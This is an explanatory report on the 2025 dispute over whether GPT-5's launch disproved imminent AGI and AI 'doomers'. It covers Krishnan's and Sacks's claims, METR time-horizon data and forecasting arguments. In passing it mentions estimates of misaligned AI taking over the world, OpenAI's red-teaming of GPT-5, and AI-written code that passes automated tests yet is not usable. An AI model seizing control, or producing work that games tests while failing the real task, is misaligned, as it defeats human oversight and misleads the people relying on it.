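# Sriram Krishnan, GPT-5 and the claim that AI doomers were proved wrong (2025)

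## What Krishnan wrote and what prompted it

In August or early September 2025, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that "this notion of imminent AGI has been a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Many people had found GPT-5 disappointing, and Krishnan's remark became part of a wider argument over whether this discredited the people who expected AGI within a few years, and whether it discredited the "doomers", as opponents call people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

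This report takes the wording of Krishnan's post from one of his critics, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and considers AGI within years a real possibility. Mowshowitz (2025) quoted the post on 9 September in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, without giving its date or the message it answered. The people whose replies he printed alongside it thought GPT-5 had prompted the post, so Krishnan presumably wrote it after the model's launch on 7 August.

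Krishnan wrote little, and other people's claims have been mixed up with his. His sentence mentions neither GPT-5 nor doomers. The "now" suggests that some recent event had settled the matter for him. GPT-5 is the obvious candidate, but the only evidence for that link is Mowshowitz's report that "GPT-5" was the one reason he had heard. Mowshowitz also wrote that Krishnan had called AGI any time soon "disproven", a paraphrase that is slightly stronger than the original because it drops "effectively". The line "The Doomer narratives were wrong" comes from David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, who made a much longer argument on X within days of GPT-5's launch. Nick Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, called Sacks's post widely discussed.

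Krishnan opens the sentence by promising to "write about this separately", and a month after the launch Mowshowitz was still looking forward to the full explanation. It is unclear whether Krishnan ever published one. The most important word in the post, "imminent", is therefore undefined. If it meant six months, the claim was modest and Mowshowitz would have let it pass, but if it meant ten years, the claim was very bold. The post also combines a judgement about policy (the idea did harm) with a judgement about fact (the idea is false). These need separate support, because a true belief can still distract a government from other business.

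People paid attention to what Krishnan wrote because Donald Trump had appointed him senior policy adviser on AI in December 2024. He held the post until June 2026. He had earlier worked at Microsoft, Facebook, Snapchat, Yahoo and Twitter before joining the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks ties between industry and government. He ran the firm's London office, which invested in blockchain and crypto companies, and left in November 2024. The Milken Institute's short biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, calls him "a key architect" of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, about two weeks before GPT-5 came out.

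The plan was largely about building data centres and getting federal agencies to use AI. Krishnan gave it three aims that September: enough energy and computing infrastructure, American companies with the resources to lead, and a world that runs on American AI rather than Chinese models or chips. Someone with that agenda has a reason to find talk of imminent AGI distracting. Market share is a sensible goal for a government if AI is a very important but otherwise normal technology, but if AGI is three years away, officials have more urgent questions about who will control it and whether anyone can. This suggests that GPT-5 confirmed a view that already suited Krishnan, though it doesn't make him wrong.

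His colleagues held a similar view before August. In February 2025, Krishnan was part of the American delegation at a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump officials at the time commonly thought fears about AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated.

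### The launch of GPT-5

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had done a lot to raise them. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Sharon Goldman (2025) recalled in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In April he postponed GPT-5 and instead released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When GPT-5 arrived, he called it a "superpower on demand" and likened using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* (2025). By late August he was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term.

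The name also raised hopes. GPT-4 had been an enormous improvement on GPT-3, and a new whole number seemed to mean another improvement of the same size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in the New York Times that Altman had implied GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. Mowshowitz replied that Altman had teased the arrival of AGI fairly soon but had never claimed that GPT-5 would be AGI.

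OpenAI released GPT-5 as a bundle of models under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the launch announcement, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the tools it needs and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Users who reach their limit get smaller "mini" versions. Subscribers to the most expensive plan also get GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer still. Two people trying GPT-5 on the same day could therefore have used quite different models.

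OpenAI called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". It reported 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming tasks. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was about 80% less likely than o3 to make a factual error in an answer, and it outperformed o3 while producing 50 to 80% less text. These were clear gains, but o3 had come out only in April, and much of the improvement over it was in cost and reliability, which a casual user would hardly notice in the first week.

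Users did notice that the launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists misleading performance graphs, rate limits, a malfunctioning router and the unexpected removal of older models from ChatGPT. The router fault probably hurt first impressions most, because when a router fails to pick the reasoning model, people judge the whole release by its weakest part. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz argued that many reviewers had made this mistake by testing the fast model instead of the thinking one.

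The loudest complaint was that GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, an older model with a warm and flattering manner that many users wanted back. OpenAI soon restored it. The company had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. On its own test, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, and it warned in its announcement that such changes can make users less satisfied. So part of the outcry was about GPT-5's personality, which doesn't indicate how far away AGI is.

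The press was mostly unimpressed. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Cal Newport quoted him in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, an essay accompanying his New Yorker article on the same question. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the paper that people had expected "to discover something totally new" but had not. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, thought this interpretation was badly mistaken but agreed that it was becoming the media consensus.

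The critics were right that GPT-5 was an incremental improvement, and their opponents mostly granted it. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had botched the release, that people had overhyped it, and that the step from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Altman attributed the modest step to a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have built "another giant model" but could not have served it to everyone who wanted it, so the company had aimed for one that was cheap to run. The two sides mainly disagreed about what an incremental GPT-5 implied for later models.

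Disappointment with GPT-5 spread quickly in Washington. Dave Kasten, whose friends there treat him as their AI policy contact, reported that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, though he did not think it had. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger advance. It predicted that policymakers would accept the story of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. Krishnan's post fits that prediction well, although he had less need than most of press coverage to form his views on AI.

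### Three different claims

Whether GPT-5 "proved" anything about AGI depends partly on what AGI means, and the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus, in the New York Times, used the standard of AI as smart and flexible as any human expert. Some people use the term for something close to an all-knowing machine. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term is vague and that its definitions mainly suit the business arrangements of whoever offers them.

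How close GPT-5 looks to AGI depends on the definition of AGI. On an internal OpenAI test of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering, GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases. Someone who judges AGI by the quality of finished work could call that most of the way there, while someone who stresses "highly autonomous" could answer that doing a task well when a person sets it up is far from doing a job.

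Three more terms recur in the dispute. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI or a similar milestone. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months, and recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation of how one could happen. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions about AI tend to combine where it is going with how fast it will get there. A forecaster can easily be right about the direction but wrong about the speed.

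With these terms it is possible to pull apart three claims that people in August 2025 often treated as one:

- AGI is not near. This is a claim about timelines, and it is the only one of the three in Krishnan's sentence.
- Takeoff will be slow. This concerns what happens once AI reaches roughly human level, and Sacks put most of his weight here.
- AI is not dangerous. This concerns how things turn out, whatever the date and the pace.

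The first two are independent. AGI might arrive in 2045 and reach superintelligence within weeks, or it might arrive in 2027 and improve at an ordinary commercial pace for a decade. A disappointing model is some evidence about when AGI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI can do AI research by itself, because GPT-5 could not.

The third claim is even further away. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of the doomers, says their basic argument is that more intelligent beings can outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals, and that AI is on course to become more intelligent than people. That argument doesn't include a date. Someone who accepts it and then learns that AGI will take twenty years instead of five has more time to prepare, but no reason to think the eventual danger is any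 less real.

Thane Ruthenis, for example, took this kind of mixed position in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay. Ruthenis was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever" (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind GPT-5), but still gave a combined chance of around 20% to outcomes in which such models transform the world or kill everyone. On this view, a system might lack general intelligence in any strict sense and still imitate it well enough to be lethal.

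OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 is a more practical example. The company treated the GPT-5 thinking model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and switched on extra safeguards, after people had spent 5,000 hours trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the step as a precaution. But it took that precaution with a model that nobody considered AGI and much of the press found disappointing.

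The three claims are partly related. More time before AGI, or slower progress after it, would give researchers and governments a better chance to notice and fix problems, so good news on either of the first two claims should lower most people's estimate of the danger, though by how much is a separate question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, thinks that takeoff speed matters much more than timelines to the case for AI risk, and that moving one's median date for AGI from six years away to fifteen makes little difference to what one should do. He makes an exception for very short timelines. He thinks a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years should change strategy substantially.

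## The case that GPT-5 counted against the doomers

Krishnan didn't give his reasons, so the best version of the argument has to come from David Sacks's post of 9 August 2025. The post is an imperfect substitute because Sacks wrote mostly about takeoff, not timelines. He called AGI "overhyped" only in passing, and he referred to "the latest releases of AI models" without naming GPT-5.

### Sacks's argument

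Sacks was attacking the idea of a fast takeoff. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted his post in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, and its core comes down to four steps:

1. The doomers predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".
2. If they were right, one model should be pulling away from the others and getting better at everything.
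3. In fact the leading models score about the same on benchmarks, companies keep overtaking each other, and models are developing different strengths, such as coding or maths.
4. So the doomers were wrong, and many companies and users will probably share control of AI.

The third step was broadly true. Sacks counted five major American companies competing at the frontier, though Lichtenberg couldn't tell which five he meant. Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects the conclusion, counted three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and thought Sacks exaggerated how similar their models were. But he wrote that the competition was closer than one would have expected. He had changed his main model several times that year, usually to one from a different company, which suggests that no company was far ahead.

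Sacks thought strong competition was good news for reasons beyond takeoff. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control, and competition makes that harder. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of a single dominant AGI.

He also argued that AI models still depended on people, because they were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed someone to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. This part of the post is closest to Krishnan's claim, since a system that needs this much supervision isn't AGI on most definitions. His description was fair for most work with AI in August 2025, but it doesn't show how long the dependence would last.

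Sacks hedged more than his opening line suggests. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. His evidence supported the claim that the doomers' scenario had not happened so far, which is much weaker than the claim that "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

### Does a close race rule out a later breakaway?

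The second step is the weak one. A fast takeoff would begin only once AI could do AI research by itself, which GPT-5 couldn't. Sacks said that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off", which is reasonable, but the leapfrogging only shows that nobody had achieved it by August 2025. *AI 2027*, the best-known fast-takeoff scenario of that year, by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others, didn't have AGI arriving in 2025.

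A close race could turn into a breakaway if AI sped up research enough. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and its AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the first has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old speed. The lead is still three months on the calendar, but the gap in ability is far larger. If AI makes research only one and a half times faster, the gap is four and a half months' worth, which is too small to call a takeoff. The size of the speed-up therefore matters far more than how close the race was beforehand, and nobody could work out the speed-up from benchmark scores in 2025.

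The example makes the doomers' case look stronger than it is in some ways. The speed-up would probably come gradually, so the second company's slightly weaker AI would be speeding up its research too. Researchers change jobs, and ideas leak. Both companies might also run short of chips, however capable their AI was. The close race of 2025 is some evidence that these forces are strong, because it suggests that no company could keep an important advance to itself for long.

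How much the close race in 2025 should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 30% chance that one company will eventually break away. They think a close race in 2025 was 95% likely if no breakaway is coming and 80% likely if one is. Seeing the close race should then lower their 30% to about 27%. To get below 10%, they would have to think the close race was nearly four times as likely without a coming breakaway as with one. Doomers who expected one lab to win through a secret insight should have changed their minds a lot, but those who expected trouble only after AI automated AI research had much less reason to.

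The clustering may also have a less comforting explanation. New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), a blog post that agreed with Sacks and dismissed doomers as a "straw-man", suggested that the companies were all exploring the same small region of possible AI designs. If so, their models might be similar because their methods were, and a company that found a much better method could still pull ahead.

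The danger might remain even if no company ever breaks away. In Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview with Kokotajlo in September 2025, the worry was about a world with "just a handful of superintelligent AI systems", whose values nobody yet knows how to specify. Srinivasan's balance of power assumes that each AI will do what its human partners want, which is the main thing the doomers dispute. Several companies racing each other might also have less time for safety work than one company with a comfortable lead.

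### Cowen, Marcus and Karpf

Cowen's endorsement matters because he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but still thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI, "whether destructive or utopian". So the argument doesn't depend on GPT-5 being a failure. Someone can think it was a good product and still see steady commercial improvement as a sign that AI will develop like other important technologies. Cowen added little reasoning of his own, though, and the objections to Sacks's second step apply to his view too.

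Gary Marcus made a different argument in his New York Times essay of 3 September, which Mind Matters (2025) quoted at length. He wrote that Altman and other technology leaders had put too much faith in scaling, the "speculative and unproven hypothesis" that training models on more data with more hardware would eventually produce AGI. If short timelines depend on scaling, and GPT-5 was a modest step after nearly three years and billions of dollars, then short timelines are less plausible. Marcus concluded that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote.

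"Decisively" was too strong. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the essay never mentioned that GPT-5 wasn't a scaled-up model and so couldn't show what scaling up would have done. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was surely bigger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale, that was even more reason to think the returns were diminishing. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since companies don't usually abandon a method that works. But a shortage of chips for serving customers, which was Altman's explanation, would have led to the same choice.

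Marcus was also less dismissive of AGI than his essay suggested. He wrote on X that anyone who thinks AGI is impossible is wrong, and that anyone who thinks it is imminent is "just as wrong". When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked about 4 to 15 years, Marcus answered, "8-15 and we might reach an agreement", adding that 4 still seemed "awfully unlikely". That would put AGI between 2033 and 2040, which, as Mowshowitz pointed out, is extremely soon for something so important. Marcus's range supports Krishnan if "imminent" means three years, but a government that believed it would still have good reason to start preparing.

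David Karpf's *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* argued that the launch counted against both AI's promoters and its doomers. He said both groups had looked at how much each model improved on the last and assumed that the pace would continue. But growth that follows an S-curve, speeding up and then levelling off, looks exponential at first. Karpf thought GPT-5 might be where the levelling off became visible, and that this threatened OpenAI's finances because investors were paying for future models far better than the current ones. Sacks agreed that the doomers were wrong, but he saw a healthy industry making steady progress.

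### Amodei's forecast about code

People who thought AGI talk was overblown could also point to a missed forecast. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He also said, with 70 or 80% confidence, that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. By September, people could check only the 90 percent forecast.

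By then, Amodei's forecast of how much code AI would write looked wrong. Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of production code. He had bet against the forecast in March, and he thought Amodei had mainly misjudged how quickly people would adopt the tools. A commenter on his essay replied that the forecast was bad because it was vague, since Amodei hadn't said whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's.

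Amodei later defended the forecast. He told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but when Benioff pressed him he said it was true "on many teams", not uniformly. A little over seven months after the forecast, Ryan Greenblatt examined it in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and thought it had failed, even if Amodei had meant only Anthropic. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. Including throwaway scripts might bring the figure close to 90%, but most people wouldn't have understood Amodei that way.

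Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true at Anthropic in 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6. That estimate seems to have been about right. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). At most other businesses the share was still about 20 to 40%, according to another Fortune article (2026).

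Amodei was a few months too early about his own company and much further off about the world. This is a good reason to discount AI executives' timelines, especially as they benefit when people believe progress is fast, but a weaker reason to dismiss AI risk. Greenblatt, who thought Amodei was wrong and should have admitted it, still put the chance of misaligned AI taking over the world within ten years at about 20%. He also warned against reading too much into the 90% figure. He guessed that engineers at that point would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

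### "A distraction and harmful"

Krishnan didn't explain the harm in his post either, but his and Sacks's other statements suggest what he had in mind. A week before GPT-5 came out, on the No Priors podcast episode *America’s Plan to Dominate the Full AI Stack with Sriram Krishnan* (2025), Krishnan discussed American AI as an export and a source of soft power, and the importance of America owning everything from the chips to the software that runs on them. Belief in imminent AGI hinders that programme in several ways.

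If officials think a company is about to build something godlike, they will want to regulate it, and Sacks feared that kind of central control more than he feared AI. Lawfare published a similar warning in a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted AGI by 2027. If people think superintelligence is that close, national security agencies can justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. Such measures could hold back the research and collaboration needed to make AI safe. But the same article treated a longer timeline as a chance to prepare, not as a reason to dismiss the whole subject as a distraction.

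The distance to AGI also matters for open models, which anyone can download and run. A company can't take a model back after releasing it, so releasing one close to AGI could be reckless. If AGI is far away, an open model is mostly a cheap and useful product. Sacks thought open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and he wanted more American companies to make them because China had gone "all-in". Krishnan took the issue seriously, and No Priors gave the argument against open models its own segment.

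The disagreement over chip exports also depends partly on timelines. If AI is an ordinary industry, selling American chips abroad wins customers and keeps them from Chinese suppliers. Amodei, however, argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that falling AI costs made export controls more important. He said the cost of reaching a given level of AI was falling about fourfold a year, but whoever had more chips could still build the better model, so a billion dollars' worth of chips would buy a rival something more powerful each year. Someone who expects those chips to produce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years will worry much more about selling them to China than someone who expects better chatbots.

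Sacks also thought that pessimism could make America lose the race with China. In a conversation with Benioff that Fortune (2026) reported in January, he cited a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. The survey doesn't show much about belief in AGI, because Americans also worry about data centres and AI in schools, and they could do so without any view on superintelligence.

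Kokotajlo later pushed back his own timeline. There is some evidence that Krishnan felt misled. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus thought all American AI policy rested on the fantasy of imminent AGI. He partly blamed the podcasts the White House listened to, including *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts.

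Krishnan wanted officials to stop thinking about AGI so that they could help American companies win. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also considers AGI a distraction, but it wants officials to restrain those companies. It argues that the supposed race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations helped the companies race.

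## The reply that one on-trend release proved little

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied to Krishnan that GPT-5 was a reasonable improvement and "basically in line with the projected trend", despite the hype and the messy launch. He called the release "not much of an update". He added that the trend itself was "pretty nuts" and that the world would change radically if it continued.

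The addition matters because "on trend" can sound like "nothing happened". Many people with short timelines expected the existing trend to continue, so an on-trend release was roughly what they had forecast. It was evidence mainly against those who had expected faster progress. Whether Miles was right depends on which trend he meant and how well anyone can measure it.

### The trend in question

Most of the critics were thinking of a measure called the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and times them, with expert estimates filling some gaps. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

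p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a record at the time. The tasks were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result doesn't mean GPT-5 could do half of everything a person does in two hours. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. At 80% reliability, its horizon was only about half an hour.

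Shakeel Hashim called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release" on launch day. A day later, in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, he decided he had been too hasty and quoted METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who considered the model "somewhat above-trend". The following week he wrote that it fitted the trend perfectly. The two descriptions are compatible because the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 was above the slower trend and close to the faster one.

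### The name and the size of the model

An X user called Prinz complained that Krishnan's proof depended on OpenAI's choice of names. OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3 four months earlier, or saved it for an unreleased reasoning model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the international olympiads in mathematics and programming, and that Prinz thought might be ready four months later. Either way, the same systems would have existed on the same dates, but people would have told a very different story about them.

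This is a good argument against reading much into the name, but the olympiad result is less impressive than it sounds. Zvi Mowshowitz played it down that autumn on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. The mathematics olympiad has six problems, and the third and sixth are usually very hard, but in 2025 the third was unusually manageable. No model scored anything on the sixth, and full marks on the other five were exactly enough for gold. Still, in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of such a result by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. So AI had advanced much faster over three years than either group expected, even if the last step surprised few people who were following closely.

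Hashim mainly argued that OpenAI hadn't scaled GPT-5 up, a point he later used against Marcus. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that the computing power used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rose roughly a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 had no such increase. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, didn't think GPT-5 was a major scale-up even over GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. Mowshowitz described GPT-5 as a refinement that OpenAI had optimised for efficiency.

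But OpenAI had already tried scaling up with GPT-4.5, a larger model that took roughly ten times as much computing power as GPT-4. It was expensive, OpenAI struggled to serve it, and few people remember it as a leap. Mowshowitz granted that making models bigger had "lost steam" relative to other methods because of the cost, though he said this was already clear from o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. This concession matters more than he suggested, because if past leaps came from hundredfold increases, as Hashim argued, and the next one is very expensive, then the trend depends on newer methods such as training models to reason, which had a track record of about a year. Hashim expected bigger models once OpenAI's new data centres were running.

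### GPT-4 or last month's rivals?

Garrison Lovely thought people were making the wrong comparison, because they had compared GPT-4 with technology from before the chatbot boom but GPT-5 with rivals that were a few months old. Epoch AI similarly said that OpenAI had released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas users had seen many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and had got used to each improvement.

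GPT-5 looks much better when compared with the original GPT-4. Lovely reported that it could handle 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, up from GPT-4's 33,000, at less than a tenth of the price per token. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 69.

New Scientist had reported that the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were smaller on many benchmarks than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely asked its reporter which ones, and got two examples. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored a few points more. On HumanEval, a coding test, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. But GPT-5 couldn't have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain on MMLU, because GPT-4 had already reached 86%. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores were still far from 100%, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved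 65% in the comparison Lovely used.

Time horizons avoid this problem because they have no maximum score, although METR can run out of long tasks. Lovely put the horizon at nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. He calculated increases of 3,230% and 2,640%, and conceded that this suggested "a relative slowdown". But the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29. The horizon doubled about 5.1 times in the first period and 4.8 times in the second, or once every 6.7 months and then once every 6.1, so the pace was, if anything, slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

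METR later revised the figures using 228 tasks instead of 170 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-4 did worse on the new set than on the old one, and GPT-5 did much better. METR didn't retest GPT-3, so the revised figure for the first period below combines an old estimate with a new one.

| | Original estimates | January 2026 estimates |
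|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 9 seconds | no new estimate |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Doubling time, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 6.7 months | 7.5 months |
| Doubling time, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |

These numbers are less certain than they look. METR's 95% range for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and people had completed and timed only five of the 31 longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cutting GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% would lengthen its doubling time from 4.9 to about 5.2 months. Even if GPT-4's true horizon were at the top of its range and GPT-5's at the bottom, the doubling time would be about 7.1 months, which is close to the long-run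 average, so it is hard to infer a slowdown from this data.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

A better objection to the critics is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. METR raised this itself in its *Research Update* (2025), published on 12 August, five days after GPT-5's launch. It had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from that February, 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged none usable as submitted. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that fixing each of those would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Most lacked adequate tests of their own or proper documentation.

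METR's sample was tiny, the projects had unusually high standards, and METR used a fairly basic set-up with a model older than GPT-5. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), did include GPT-5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing where they came from. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this strictness, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. GPT-5's code was of noticeably lower quality than that of Anthropic's recent models.

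So GPT-5's horizon for finished, usable work was probably well under two hours. This matters a lot to anyone hoping to replace programmers, but less to the argument about trends. If untidy code reduces every model's horizon by the same fraction, the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be misleading if the gap were growing, and METR found some sign that it was. The share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considered this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis of only the models that were the best available at their release.

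### How far one release should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. They think an on-trend GPT-5 was 60% likely if AGI is that close, because in some of those cases OpenAI would have released something much better, and 80% likely if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrative. After seeing the release, they should believe in AGI by 2030 with probability

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

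That is a real change but nowhere near a disproof. To get below 5%, they would need evidence about eight times more likely if AGI is far off than if it is near. The evidence might have been that strong if GPT-5 had failed to beat o3 at all and Google and Anthropic had stalled in the same months.

Even the direction of the change depends on what someone expected. A sceptic who thought AI was about to hit a wall should have been somewhat surprised that GPT-5 stayed on trend. If we swap the two likelihoods, making the release 80% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely otherwise, the 30% rises to about 36%. People who disagreed about GPT-5 may have disagreed mostly about what they should expect to see in August 2025 if AGI were not coming by 2030.

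Mowshowitz's view moved closer to Krishnan's. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his timelines had become "modestly longer". He explained that an on-trend result could have this effect because much of his probability of very early AGI had come from the chance of a big surprise, such as another advance on the scale of reasoning models. Each month without one reduced that chance, even though everything else went as expected. He thought AGI in 2025 had become at least ten times less likely over about four months. His probability for 2026 had fallen quite a lot, and his probability for 2027 had also fallen, but his probability for 2030 had barely changed.

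### What "imminent" meant

Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable for Krishnan to reject imminent AGI if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what else OpenAI had in development. He was willing to rule out full AGI in 2026 but not in 2027, although he would have bet heavily against it. His loosely held guess was 2031. But he normally used "imminent" to mean years instead of decades, and in that sense he thought Krishnan was plainly wrong.

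He also suspected that people were switching between the two meanings. He wrote that people who said imminent AGI had been proven wrong often defended only a very narrow window of time when pressed, and then made policy as if AGI were certainly decades away. The complaint is fair if it describes Krishnan, because a data centre or an export rule can last for many years, and a claim about the next twelve months is little help in deciding on one.

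Mowshowitz wondered whether Sacks or Krishnan would also call a prediction by Jason Calacanis "proven false". Calacanis, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, had predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. Mowshowitz considered this absurd unless superintelligence came first.

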